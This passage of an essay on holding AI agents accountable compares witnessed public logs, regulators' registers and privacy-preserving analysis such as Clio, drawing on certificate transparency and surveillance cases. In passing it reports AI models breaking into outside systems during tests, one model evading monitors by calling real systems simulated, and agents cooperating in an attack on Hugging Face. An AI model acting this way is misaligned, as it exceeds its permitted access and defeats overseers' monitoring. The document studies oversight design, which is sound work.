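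| Single point of failure | The bank's servers | One breach exposes customers of every bank | Few, if others have copies | Nobody can rebuild lost content from hashes |
| Cost | Low | Moderate for storage, high for security and staff | Low | Low, plus the cost of witnesses |
| Power to compel | Courts only | Strong | Needs a law or a gatekeeper | Needs a law or a gatekeeper |

Storage matters little to the choice between open and centralised records. At the price assumed earlier, storing six months of records from 1,000 banks of this size would cost about $36,000 a month. Securing a central store of those banks' conversations would cost far more than storing them. If each bank instead published a 32-byte root every five minutes, it would publish about 9 kilobytes a day, excluding signatures.

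### Public logs of website certificates

The best evidence for open records comes from the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and any careless one can issue a certificate for a site whose owner never requested it.

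In July 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, which attackers used to intercept traffic from Iran. One of the certificates covered google.com, and Google found out only by chance, according to *Certificate Transparency*, an introduction to the public logging system of the same name. The project's *Our Story* traces the logs back to this attack.

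Under the new system, authorities submit certificates to logs that anyone can read. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered. Google launched the first log in March 2013.

Browsers then made logging compulsory in stages. Chrome began with extended validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the company behind the site, and required logging for those issued from January 2015. It extended the rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018, and Firefox began enforcing the rule on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Chrome covers the page with a warning if a site's certificate lacks the logs' promises to record it, so most websites can't use certificates from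 an authority that avoids the logs.

#### What the logs exposed

On 14 September 2015, an authority owned by Symantec issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Eijdenberg (2015) reported that Google discovered it in the logs. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the site owners' knowledge.

*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more questionable certificates after a few minutes with the logs. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, which meant its first count had covered less than 1% of the eventual total.

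Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, and all the major platforms eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. The logs also showed that another authority, WoSign, had backdated certificates.

Log operators make mistakes too. In 2016, it emerged that Izenpe, a Spanish authority that ran a log, had reused the log's signing key for testing and accidentally produced a split view. Izenpe lost its status as a log operator.

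#### Where the system is weak

A public record helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's service for looking up websites. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025, when three were still valid.

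Cloudflare sells a service that warns customers about such certificates, but in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) it admits that it "failed three times" to watch for them itself. Its system didn't raise alerts for numerical addresses, had too little filtering to cope with the volume, and didn't have alerts switched on for all its domains. Cloudflare also misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. It calls the discovery lucky, because most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require logging, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

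The logs are also less independent than they look. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) used automated proofs and found that the system holds authorities to account only if the logs are honest. Browsers generally accept a certificate if two of the seven or eight log operators they trust have promised to log it. Two dishonest operators could therefore make that promise for a false certificate and then leave it out.

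Browsers could catch this by requesting proof that a log had included the certificate, but the request would reveal to the log's operator which sites a person visits. None of the browsers Treitz examined makes such requests. Chrome instead sends Google's monitor a random sample of certificates from users who have opted in. Because so many people use Chrome, Google in effect decides which logs count, even for other browsers. Google also runs some of those logs.

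Cost has helped to keep the number of operators small. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) puts the yearly cloud bill for the logs run by Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, at close to seven figures. Several important logs also failed to add certificates within the usual 24 hours. A newer design avoids that delay and stores the log as simple files. The first log of this type costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*.

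Lower costs have not yet led certificate authorities to spread their certificates more evenly across logs. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a mailing-list post about usage in 2026, reports that Let's Encrypt appears to be the only authority dividing its certificates evenly among the usable logs. The others mostly rely on logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo.

### Why conversations are harder to open

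A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it reveals little, but a transcript of a bank customer's conversation with an AI system may contain the customer's account history. The bank can publish a hash of the transcript instead, but then only people who are allowed to see the transcript itself can check it for faults.

Certificates also have readers with a reason to check them and the knowledge to do so. Google knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one. The bank's customers know which payments they asked for, and each could check a private view of their own entries. But a person rejected by an agent that screens job applications can't tell from that one decision whether the agent treats a whole group unfairly.

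Enforcement is the largest difference. A few browser makers control every certificate authority's access to its market, so they can enforce logging. A payment network could do the same for agents that move money, by rejecting any payment without a receipt from a witnessed log. Agents that give advice or write software don't all go through a single intermediary that could enforce such a rule.

### Registers run by the state

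The EU is building a database of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Under Article 71, providers register their systems, and public authorities register the ones they use. Most of the information must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. A private bank doesn't have to register its use of a credit-scoring system that it buys from another company.

Parts of the database will be closed to the public. The preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, provides a separate, secure section for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Only regulators and the Commission will see the entries for tests in real conditions, unless the provider agrees to publish them. The public will therefore see least about some of the uses in which a mistake can deprive people of their liberty.

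The database will at least show which companies have exempted themselves by judging their Annex III systems not to be high-risk. The European Commission wanted to drop registration for these systems, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the duty survived, with simpler information requirements. The high-risk rules start only in December 2027, so there is no compliance rate yet. Even a complete database would describe the systems without recording what they did in use.

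Since March 2022, China has required filings from companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people. They must file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within ten working days of launch. The regulator receives a self-assessment, while the public sees little more than the company, the product and a short description of the algorithm. Under a related scheme for generative AI, the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Readers can't tell from that total how many services should have registered, or whether any of the registered ones behaved as described.

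The US register of crashes involving automated vehicles comes closer to a record of events. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes, and it publishes the data. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the description of the crash, the software version and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla has used this option widely, so readers can count its reported crashes but can't tell what happened in them or which software version was in use.

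The order also depends on companies reporting honestly and on time. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had struck, then dragged the person about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

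NHTSA could pursue both companies because crashes leave injured people, police reports and damaged cars. Many failures by AI agents leave no evidence outside the deployer's own systems, so a deployer could more easily omit them from a register.

### How keepers abuse central records

A body that holds everyone's records can use them for purposes it never announced. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that governments and companies use to watch or select people. They call a system centralised if executive authorities control it and it draws on many sources of data. The most centralised were Sfera, the face recognition system in Moscow's metro, and IJOP, a policing platform in the Chinese region of Xinjiang.

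The authorities introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. Police also arrested some past protesters ahead of major holidays, when no protest was under way. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement, so it did not restrain this use. IJOP combines medical, location, utility and communications data with records of second-hand cars to pick out members of the Uyghur minority for detention.

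The most fragmented system was Flock Safety's network of number-plate cameras, which operates in more than 6,000 American cities. Businesses, residents' associations and police forces each own the data from their cameras. Some share it informally, which has let federal agencies bypass state limits. Police must record a reason for each search, but investigations found that many entries were too vague for a useful audit. Sania and colleagues argue that such networks are hard to regulate or dismantle because no single party is clearly responsible.

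These six cases can't show whether central or fragmented systems cause more abuse. The researchers chose well-known and controversial systems, relied on public sources, and looked for features that enable abuse before studying any that prevent it. The systems also monitor people, whereas the bank's log is meant to monitor an agent. But the log contains customers' messages and payments, so an official with access to a thousand banks' logs could search them for particular people.

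The reasons users entered for searches in Flock's network suggest that any keeper of conversation records should require a case number for each search, and that someone outside the regulator should compare a sample of searches with the case files. If a regulator's employee can open a conversation after typing only "investigation", the record of that search is useless for checking whether it was justified.

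### Arguments for open and central control

#### Open design with closed data

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that the public will trust a powerful monitoring system only if its design is open and decentralised. They were writing about detecting weapons built with advanced nanotechnology, but the same reasoning applies to logs of AI agents.

They compare three kinds of monitoring. Top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse. Letting the people being watched also watch the watchers makes abuse harder, but everyone loses privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that check one another and reveal information to people only when it meets criteria agreed in advance, called tripwires. The software in this network is open to inspection, but the data stays closed.

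A tripwire could detect the 60 fraudulent payments. Each bank would send a coded version of the recipient's account number whenever an agent paid a new recipient. If more than ten banks sent the same code in a day, the system would release those entries to the regulator. The banks would need a shared secret to produce matching codes, and anyone who had it could test guesses about account numbers, so the regulator shouldn't have it.

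The strongest objection is that a tripwire has to be set in advance. Anthropic's monitors missed most of one model's attack because their designers had not foreseen an agent that described real systems as simulated. Someone also has to choose the criteria, and that person has much of the power the design is supposed to remove. Peterson and colleagues concede that such a network would be difficult to build. Their own example, an American surveillance programme called ThinThread, is also discouraging. It encrypted personal data until a judge found probable cause, but the government cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

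#### Rivals that report each other

In a talk summarised in *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, the physicist and science fiction writer David Brin argues for sousveillance, in which ordinary people watch the powerful. He concedes that a majority could use the same openness to oppress a minority, and hopes that a strong social dislike of nosiness would prevent it.

Brin applies the idea to AI in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. Every AI system above a certain ability level would have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", an identifying core stored in a specific piece of hardware. Anyone could query that hardware to confirm which system they were dealing with, and refuse to do business with systems that failed the check. Less capable systems would need a registered one to vouch for them. AI systems would also earn rewards, such as more computing power, for exposing each other's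 misconduct, because people will soon be too slow to catch it.

Brin doubts that registration codes alone would work, since a clever system could forge them. He also thinks a central registration agency, which the identity consultant Guy Huntington has proposed, would move too slowly. The most promising part of Brin's plan is the refusal to deal with unverified systems, because browsers made certificate logging work in the same way, by rejecting certificates that weren't logged. But browsers succeeded because a few companies could set the rule for nearly everyone. Under Brin's plan, millions of separate businesses would each be tempted to accept a cheap unregistered agent.

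The plan also assumes that AI systems would rather report each other than cooperate. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but this doesn't refute Brin, because most of them were copies of one model and he wants independent rivals of roughly equal strength. Brin admits in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* that such rivalry would be difficult to set up.

#### A body that can compel

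One argument for a central body is that a regulator with legal powers can force an unwilling company to hand over transcripts, which an open log can't do. California's attorney general used such powers to subpoena OpenAI. A regulator can also read trade secrets and customers' data without publishing them, and connect records that no single company would think to compare.

In his talk, Brin attributes a more sweeping version of this argument to Chinese intellectuals. In his account, they argue that if a small group could one day kill everyone, only a central authority that sees everything could spot the danger in time. Brin replies that centralised societies are stable but bad at noticing their own mistakes, and that people discover most errors by checking each other as equals. He supports this reply with history but not with measurements.

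The Symantec case gives his reply some support. Certificate authorities undergo regular audits, and Symantec had just investigated itself, yet outsiders using public logs found more false certificates within minutes. A central body can miss things in the same way, and if its records are secret, nobody else can notice. It may also have a reason to hide what it missed, since a regulator that overlooked 60 fraudulent payments for a month would be reluctant to publish the dates it received the records.

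### Combining the designs

The designs can work together because they protect against different parties. For agents that move money, a sensible combination would have these parts:

1. A gateway outside the agent's control writes a record of each payment before releasing the money.
2. The bank keeps the content, and independent witnesses sign the roots.
3. Customers can see the entries for their own accounts and get a signed receipt for each action.
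4. The regulator receives coded details of payments to new recipients, and can demand full records for a named case.
5. A public register lists each agent, its version, its approval rule and the witnesses for its log.
6. The regulator's own searches go into a tamper-evident log that a court or another authority reads.

On Wednesday, the regulator would see that 20 banks' agents had paid the same new recipient and could demand the 60 conversations. If the bank's administrator had deleted one, the signed root would prove that an entry was missing. Researchers could compare the approval rule in the public register with what the banks' customers reported.

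The combination costs more than a private log, and small deployers might struggle to run it. A bank with one agent that answers questions about opening hours needs only a private log with occasional outside checkpoints.

If each bank chooses its own witnesses, it can pick friendly ones, and if the regulator chooses them all, the records again depend on one body. Banks, consumer groups and the regulator could instead each name some of the witnesses, and every root would need a signature from at least one witness named by each group. A false history would then need signatures from witnesses named by all three, though any one group could halt the log by withdrawing its witnesses.

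## Whether a society with weak surveillance can check its machines

In the combined design, the regulator can demand the conversations of 60 bank customers. This works only if the regulator has staff and legal powers, and if people accept that an official may read what they wrote to their bank. Many societies lack such a regulator or such acceptance. A society has weak surveillance if its institutions observe little of what people do, whether by law, by choice or for lack of means.

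A society may have weak surveillance because it chooses not to watch its people or because it lacks the means to. In the first kind, police need a warrant to read messages and companies must delete personal data they no longer need. It has to find a way to check AI systems without undoing those protections. The second kind has few inspectors, slow courts and little technical expertise. It might welcome an audit of a bank's AI agent but have nobody to carry one out.

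### Why machines may be easier to watch

A customer's right to a private conversation doesn't extend to the software on the other end. No free society makes its citizens record everything they do, but a bank can build an agent that can't move money without leaving a record. An observer would also need to reach only a few companies instead of millions of homes, because, as *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out, the reasoning of leading models passes through a small number of cloud providers.

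The 2026 essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* makes it a general rule that machines have no privacy, and it counts companies and governments as machines. They may have legitimate secrets, but an automatic checker could examine them and disclose only whether a given claim is true. The essay treats refusing such a check as a confession if the check demonstrably reveals nothing that the organisation has good reason to hide.

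Its best example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Other exchanges, such as Kraken, put their customers' balances into a Merkle tree, so each customer could confirm that the total included their own balance without seeing anyone else's. FTX didn't, and by the time it collapsed in 2022, it had spent billions of dollars in customer deposits.

But FTX is a single case with a known ending. A refusal is stronger evidence that an organisation has something to hide when honest organisations rarely refuse. Suppose 10 companies out of 100 have something to hide, and all 10 refuse a check. If 30 of the 90 honest companies also refuse because they fear leaks or costs, only 10 of the 40 companies that refuse, or 25%, have something to hide. If the check is so safe and cheap that only one honest company refuses, the share rises to 10 out of 11, or 91%. The rule therefore works only once someone has built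 a check that honest companies have almost no reason to refuse.

Readers who commented on the essay doubted that such checks exist for its more ambitious examples, such as a cloud company proving that it doesn't train AI on its customers' data, or a government proving that it watches only people named in warrants. One commenter objected that both cases involve too much data for zero-knowledge proofs to be practical, and that proving cryptocurrency balances is far easier. Even according to the essay, these proofs currently suit small amounts of data that someone has already authenticated. Without that authentication, the company could give the checker only the data that makes it look good.

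Another commenter argued that a sufficiently cautious organisation will see any outside access as a security risk, so anyone proposing a check must show that the risk is low. But the commenter still considered it a warning sign if an organisation won't help develop or test any check. This weaker rule is easier to defend. A regulator could ask a company that refuses one method to propose another, and look more closely at any company that can't.

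### Records of machines are also records of people

The bank's log contains what the customer wrote and which employee approved the payment, so a society that monitors the agent can end up monitoring both of them too, even if it never intended to.

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) studied these side effects in *Accountability Capture*. The title phrase describes an organisation reshaping its work to produce the records that an accountability rule requires. They recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through an online survey platform, screened them for experience with algorithmic systems, and stopped when 100 had completed the full survey. Those 100 came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

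| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It records information about users | 41% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Employees have tried to resist or evade the record-keeping | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after it began | 22% |
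| Possible reuse of the data is a concern | 18% |
| The organisation has to record things it would prefer not to | 16% |

More respondents reported using records to monitor staff than to comply with the law. Some described colleagues becoming depressed or less focused, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". Staff resistance can also make the records unreliable. One respondent had seen people change data in bulk to meet their targets before an audit, then change it back afterwards.

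Of the 58 respondents who agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive, and some reported that colleagues had become more careful. The survey recorded what 100 people on a paid platform believed about their employers, and the systems they described ranged from hiring to logistics. It shows that these effects occur, but not how common they are among companies that use AI agents.

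If the bank stored how long an employee looked at each payment, the records would help to expose approvals given by reflex, but they would also let managers time their staff. The bank could store the times under employee codes and leave the list matching codes to names with an outside auditor, who would open it only for a disputed payment.

#### The ChatGPT logs

A record kept for one purpose can become evidence for another. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT conversations to support their case. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users' requests and privacy laws called for deletion.

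On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user or a privacy law required deletion. The duty ended on 26 September 2025, but the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. If someone in Ohio deleted a chat covered by the order in June 2025, OpenAI still held a copy after the duty ended.

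The court then had to decide how many chats the publishers could see. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed handing over only the chats that a keyword search linked to the publishers' works, but in January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for all 20 million. The judge accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules adequately protected those interests.

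OpenAI had attacked the demand in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, replied in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the logs that safety investigators need. Without stored transcripts, Anthropic could not have found the break-ins by its models.

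Removing personal details led to another dispute. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that OpenAI redacted the 20 million chats so heavily that they became "unusable", and that it had deleted or compressed billions of others. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the preservation order. Whoever is right, a company that redacts the chats itself can damage the evidence against it while protecting its users, and outsiders can't easily tell which it intended.

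### Models that people run themselves

If a person downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, nobody else may have a record of how they use it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues note in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that the developer then can't verify how people use the model or technically prevent dangerous uses. A licence may let the developer sue over a forbidden use, but only if the developer finds out about it.

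The model's software could keep a log, but the computer's owner could delete the log or turn off logging. To prevent that, a government would need chips or software that record what people do at home and that owners can't alter. A society that limits surveillance by choice would have to give up that protection to use them.

Some proposals would leave homes alone and monitor only the data centres where companies train the largest models. Critics object that this limit would not last. If developers learn to train capable models over ordinary internet connections, as INTELLECT-2's organisers have begun to do, the monitoring authority would miss those models and have a reason to monitor smaller machines too. Critics also doubt that governments would choose the most private design available, and fear that an authority able to see every large model would come to decide which ones people may use.

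This is a prediction about politics, and no data-centre scheme has run long enough to test it. But Moscow's metro cameras, introduced to let riders pay fares, show that such growth can happen. A law could set a minimum size of computer that inspectors may examine and require a new vote to lower it. That would slow any growth and make it public, though a later parliament could still approve it.

### Giving the answer without the records

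Structured transparency is an attempt to reveal only the answer a verifier needs. Bluemke and colleagues describe it as deciding who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. They identify four problems with simply handing over a file:

- **Copying.** Once the regulator has the bank's file, nothing technical stops an official from passing it on.
- **Bundling.** The proof that an employee approved a payment may come with the customer's whole conversation.
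- **Editing.** The bank can change the file before sending it.
- **Oversight of the overseer.** A trusted body could solve the other three problems by seeing everything, but someone would then have to watch that body.

Suppose the regulator wants to know whether every payment to a new recipient in November had an employee's approval. The approach has five parts, which the bank could put into practice like this:

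| Part | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Input privacy: using data without reading it | A program checks the records inside secure hardware, so the regulator's staff never see them |
| Output privacy: an answer that doesn't expose the data behind it | The program returns only "yes" or "no" |
| Input verification: proof of where the data came from | The program compares the records with the ledger and with the roots that witnesses signed in November |
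| Output verification: proof that the calculation was correct | An attestation shows that the agreed program ran |
| Flow governance: control over changes to the arrangement | The program accepts a new question only if the bank, the regulator and a consumer group all sign it |

This works well for a precise question about structured records. It is much less useful when investigators don't yet know what to ask, as when Anthropic's staff first searched their transcripts. The secure hardware also shares the weaknesses of other forms of attestation.

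Even totals can reveal something about one person. Suppose an official asks how many customers in a town disputed a payment, then asks again with one customer left out. If the totals are 41 and 40, that customer disputed a payment.

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the answers. It guarantees that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any answer by no more than a fixed factor, written e^ε. If ε is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. For a count to which each person adds at most one, the standard method is then off by two on average. Each further question weakens the guarantee. Two questions at 0.5 add up to an ε of 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7.

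An error of two hardly matters in a total of 4,000 disputed payments. But if the regulator wants to know whether there was one unapproved payment or none, the noise hides the answer. The method protects individuals by making single events hard to see, and investigators are often looking for a single event.

### Clio: reading conversations and reporting totals

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the best-documented system for learning from conversations without having people read them. Anthropic built it to study how people use Claude. It works in five steps:

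1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group, again without private information.
4. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
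5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories, which staff can browse.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio sorted 94% of them into the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private data. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

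Clio can find patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and banned them as a coordinated network. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. One €900 payment, for example, would go unnoticed in a group called something like "help with card fees".

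When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it removes some of the privacy protection. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a few authorised employees may see them. Clio then helps the company watch its users. That may be justified when someone is attacking other people's systems, but the privacy results from the research version don't apply to this use.

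#### Outsiders ask their own questions

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 but received only categories and totals. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude tasks that affected others or were hard to undo.

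The researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they had trouble spotting mistakes in the categories. According to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), if a question asks Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even when nothing went wrong. A regulator who used the tool carelessly could greatly overestimate how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic also reviewed the results first and withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, not counting one question whose results it removed entirely. The pilot excluded business customers, so it provided no information about agents like the bank's.

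#### How private the totals are

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. The team identified nobody, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a less comforting result from their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from a public collection, then tested whether an attacker who could add conversations to the data could learn a patient's disease from the summaries. The attacker already knew the patient's age, gender and five symptoms. With Claude models running the system, the attack produced an answer for 26% of targets when the dataset had 1,000 conversations, 8% when it had 10,000 and 2% when it had 100,000. In the largest dataset, every answer was correct. These runs omitted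 the final privacy check, which the researchers tested separately and found unreliable.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know in advance which period or question a study covered. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which should make attacks harder.

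*Urania* (2025) builds differential privacy into a similar system, which gives a firmer guarantee because protection doesn't depend on a model obeying instructions to omit private details. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that Google has since used Urania to study requests for AI-generated images. The system suits questions about common uses but, like any method that hides individuals, has difficulty with rare events.

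#### When privacy techniques encourage collection

A privacy technique can work perfectly and still leave people more closely watched. Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, argue that companies use these techniques to keep data outside the legal definition of personal data, and then collect and combine more of it. They cite a deal in which Google and Mastercard used cryptography to combine their users' data without showing each other the original data.

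The same could happen with AI logs. A bank that reports only totals may feel free to keep every conversation indefinitely. Clio hides conversations from analysts, but the company needs the originals to run it, and a court can order the company to preserve them.

Yew and colleagues don't reject the techniques. They point to a study of pay gaps in Boston in which employers contributed wage data for a calculation that everyone knew beforehand. The bank could follow that example by publishing the questions it will ask of its logs, setting a deletion date and requiring fresh approval for any new use.

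### Checks that rely less on logs

#### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what is missing from the records, such as the fact that someone switched off a safety filter. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers when they report serious dangers, and requires large developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports.

Whistleblowers can report only what they notice, and automation leaves fewer people able to notice anything. If the bank's agent made the €900 payment without asking for approval, no employee saw it happen. Heavy logging can also discourage reports, because a list of everyone who opened a transcript would help managers work out who leaked it. An outside body could hold that list and refuse to release it to managers trying to identify a whistleblower.

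#### Liability

A company that has to pay for damage it can't explain has a reason to keep good records even if no regulator is watching. The bank is already in this position with unauthorised payments.

New EU product liability rules go further. They cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if it doesn't, presume the product was defective. This resembles the essay's rule about refusal, except that the company can still try to prove the product wasn't defective. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the €900.

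Liability depends on victims knowing they were harmed and on courts being able to help them. It does little for a rejected job applicant who never learns that an AI agent made the decision, or for anyone in a country where a lawsuit takes ten years.

#### Public traces

Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from information anyone can obtain, such as public posts, software repositories and company filings. Bollinger and colleagues reviewed research and interviewed 14 experts to assess whether such information could be used to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They rated 12 kinds of trace by how feasible each is to collect and how useful it would be.

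| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users publish, showing manipulation or disobedience | High | High |
| Output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run leading models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or a system copying itself to other machines | Low without a regulator's access | High |
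| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

Only the first two of the 12 traces scored high on both counts. One project, the Loss of Control Observatory, has documented hundreds of incidents from conversations that users published. Because users choose to share these conversations, collecting them requires no surveillance, but the collection will miss incidents that users don't notice or don't want to publish.

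The experts had most confidence in network traffic to the model providers. Cloud companies and network operators hold most of this data, so it isn't really public, and collecting it widely would also show which people use AI and when. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources can complement other methods but can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Agents also leave fewer visible traces as they move from the cloud to private machines.

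They published in June 2026 and had no confirmed incident to test their methods on. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. One of Anthropic's break-ins also left a public trace, the malicious package on PyPI. PyPI's systems detected that the package was dangerous, but no one publicly connected it to Claude at the time.

### Three cases

What each society can check depends mostly on where the model runs and whose systems its actions pass through.

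#### A leading model on its developer's servers

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during the developers' own tests and training, when the models were not serving customers. Developers can therefore give outside investigators complete transcripts of this work with little risk to the public's privacy, although they may need to remove employees' names and data stolen from victims. Attestation can show which software is running without revealing what users wrote.

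Misuse by customers is harder to check. Totals can show that many people ask for legal advice, but finding hijacked accounts can require comparing an account's requests over time. A society that accepts such comparisons allows some surveillance, but it can limit the intrusion by having software read conversations first, keeping the data only briefly, and requiring a stated reason before a person opens a conversation.

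A country without strong institutions may have no power over a developer abroad, and has to rely on what foreign evaluators publish. But a university there could cheaply run the statistical test for hosts of open models, which doesn't need the host's permission.

#### Agents inside a company

Here a society can check a lot without reading conversations, because the agent's important actions pass through systems that the company controls. An auditor can confirm that every payment to a new recipient had an approval, that the agent ran the documented version with the documented limits, and that it connected only to destinations on an approved list. Giving agents separate accounts keeps employees' activity out of the audit.

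Some questions still require personal records. To find out whether the customer agreed to the €900 payment, someone has to read Tuesday's conversation. The customer can consent to that, so a complaint is a good trigger for opening a full transcript. Unfair treatment of a whole group is harder to check, because the auditor needs to know who belongs to the group. A calculation on encrypted data could compare refusal rates between groups, as the Boston study compared wages.

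If the state has no capable auditor, a payment network could enforce witnessed logging. This would bring some order to payments, but the rules would come from a private and possibly foreign company, and a customer who found a missing entry might have no court to turn to.

#### A downloaded model on a private computer

Anyone can hash a downloaded model file to confirm that it matches the published one, and researchers can test what the model can do, but neither check shows how the model's owner uses it.

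The next chance to check the model's work comes when it reaches someone else's system. A bank can refuse a payment that lacks a valid credential, a website can turn away an unsigned agent, and a software library can scan what people upload. None of them needs to know whether a person or a model is responsible. Both kinds of society can use these checks, although one with few institutions will depend on services run elsewhere.

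If a downloaded model's work never leaves the owner's computer, or leaves it only as text the owner copies by hand, nobody can check it without watching the owner. Testing before release matters more for these models because the developer also can't recall a file people have already downloaded.
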